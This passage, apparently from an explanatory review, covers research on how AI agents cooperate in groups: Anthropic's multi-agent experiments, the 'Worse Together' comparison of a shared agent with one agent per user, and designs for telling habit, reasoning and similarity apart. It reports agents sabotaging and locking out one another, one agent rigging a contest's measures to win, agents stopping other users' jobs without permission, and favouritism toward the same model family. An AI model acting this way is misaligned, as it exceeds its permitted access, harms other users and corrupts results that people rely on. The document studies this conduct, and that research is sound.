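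In 400 attempts per model, groups of Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model in these tests, chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from tossing one coin for the whole group. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents had nothing to gain by withholding what they knew, so conflicting incentives can't explain the groups' failures.

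In Anthropic's third experiment, the agents had incompatible goals. Three copies of a model had four hours to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Some locked the others out of the system.

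Each model had 120 runs. A run ended in a truce if all three agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter some other way.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Mostly by force or without a settlement |

Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. But more capable models were not always more peaceful. The Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace with them.

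The sabotage may have been a reasonable response to a false belief. An agent that thinks it faces a vandal has little reason to negotiate, but it can look for a compromise once it realises the others have their own orders. The truces are harder to explain as best responses, because an agent whose only goal was to finish its rewrite would have gained nothing by agreeing to stop unless it expected to lose. Many agents apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to intervene, which suggests that they had aims beyond their instructions.

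In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed on a mechanism of their own, a contest that the fastest version would win. One agent manipulated the design, looking for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. It won, and the others gave up their assignments.

### One shared agent or one for each user

When several people need the same resource, they can share one agent or each have their own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios across four settings, using up to five models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. When each person had their own agent, the agents could message one another.

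| Setting | What counts as success | Opus 5: shared agent | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: shared agent | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers share a queue for testing and merging code | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
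| Patients share a clinic's calendar | The urgent patient gets a slot in time and the displaced patient gets a new one | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal, booking or trip, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

Some of this gap could come from conflicting interests, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but much of the behaviour doesn't look like skilful self-interest. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. An agent that submits no jobs gets nothing for its user. It might be leaving the budget for more important work, but the teams' low scores show that this work often went unfinished too.

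Models also differed in how often they interfered with other users' jobs. In the same setting, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank these jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so leaving other users' jobs alone may have lowered the group's score.

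The assistants' difficulties had a simpler cause. An agent could check out before the software showed it new messages, so although the agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the special request, it had seen the request only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. Agents honoured 56 to 68 per cent of the requests they had seen and 19 to 36 per cent of the others. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed orders succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when rerun without it.

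Instructions made a large difference in the clinic. Agents often put urgent patients on a waiting list or gave them a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. After the researchers told the agents to book a visit the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call, success rose to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and 92 per cent for Sonnet 5. Both teams then did better than a shared agent that lacked those instructions. In the computing-budget task, teams of four and eight also beat the shared agent after the researchers added a leader told to rank jobs by value.

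These fixes redesign the game or supply a convention. They worked because one designer controlled the whole setting, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents who meet by chance may have no leader or common instructions. The researchers are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark, MAMUBench, so that others can test new models and new rules.

### Telling reasoning, habit and similarity apart

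An agent may cooperate because it has worked out that cooperation benefits it, because its training made cooperation a habit, or because it expects a copy of itself to do the same. These explanations predict different behavior with new partners. A habit may survive a change of partner, for example, while cooperation based on similarity should disappear when the partner is a different model.

There is evidence that agents conform out of habit. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents converged on one of two meaningless options even though they got no reward for agreeing. With the naming conventions discussed earlier, agents earned points for agreeing, so a habit of conforming would have looked the same as a best response.

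Copies also act alike when they would do better to act differently. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of a project the same name. In another, agents competing for a limited computer system all flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Similarity helps players in Hi-Lo, where they need to match, but it hurts after a dropped phone call, when one person should call back and the other should wait.

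An agent may also cooperate because it cares about the other agent. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five models and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to show more regard for members of their own model family. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma values each point the other player gets at w times one of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the agent will cooperate if w is above 2/3. If w is that high only for its copies, the agent will favour them even if it doesn't treat its own choice as evidence about theirs.

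Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one feature of the Prisoner's Dilemma at a time.

| Reason for cooperating | Change that should end it |
|---|---|
| Planning for later rounds | The game has only one round |
| A habit tied to familiar wording | The same payoffs come with an unfamiliar story and labels |
| Expecting a copy to choose alike | The agent learns that the copy has already cooperated |
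| Concern for the other player | Cooperating no longer raises the other player's payoff |

The third change works because an agent that already knows the other's choice learns nothing more about it from its own, so it does better by defecting. Researchers could also check for similarity by varying how often the two agents' choices actually match and seeing whether cooperation starts near 5/7, the threshold calculated earlier.

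In the pricing game, researchers could force one seller to undercut the rest for a single round. Sellers who understood the arrangement would punish the undercutting and later restore the high price, while those who only copied the lowest listing would lower their prices and keep them low. Hadfield and Koh cite research suggesting that simpler pricing programs may instead keep prices high only because they have never tried enough alternatives.

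For the shared resources in *Worse Together*, the most useful change would be to give every agent in a team the same goal, the total value for all users, without changing the messages or tools. If the gap between teams and a shared agent closed, conflicting goals would be the main cause, and if it remained, the cause would be communication or habit. Researchers could then mix models within a team to see how much the results depend on the agents being copies of the same model. Running the 74 benchmark scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so it makes sense to start with the matrix games, which use far fewer.
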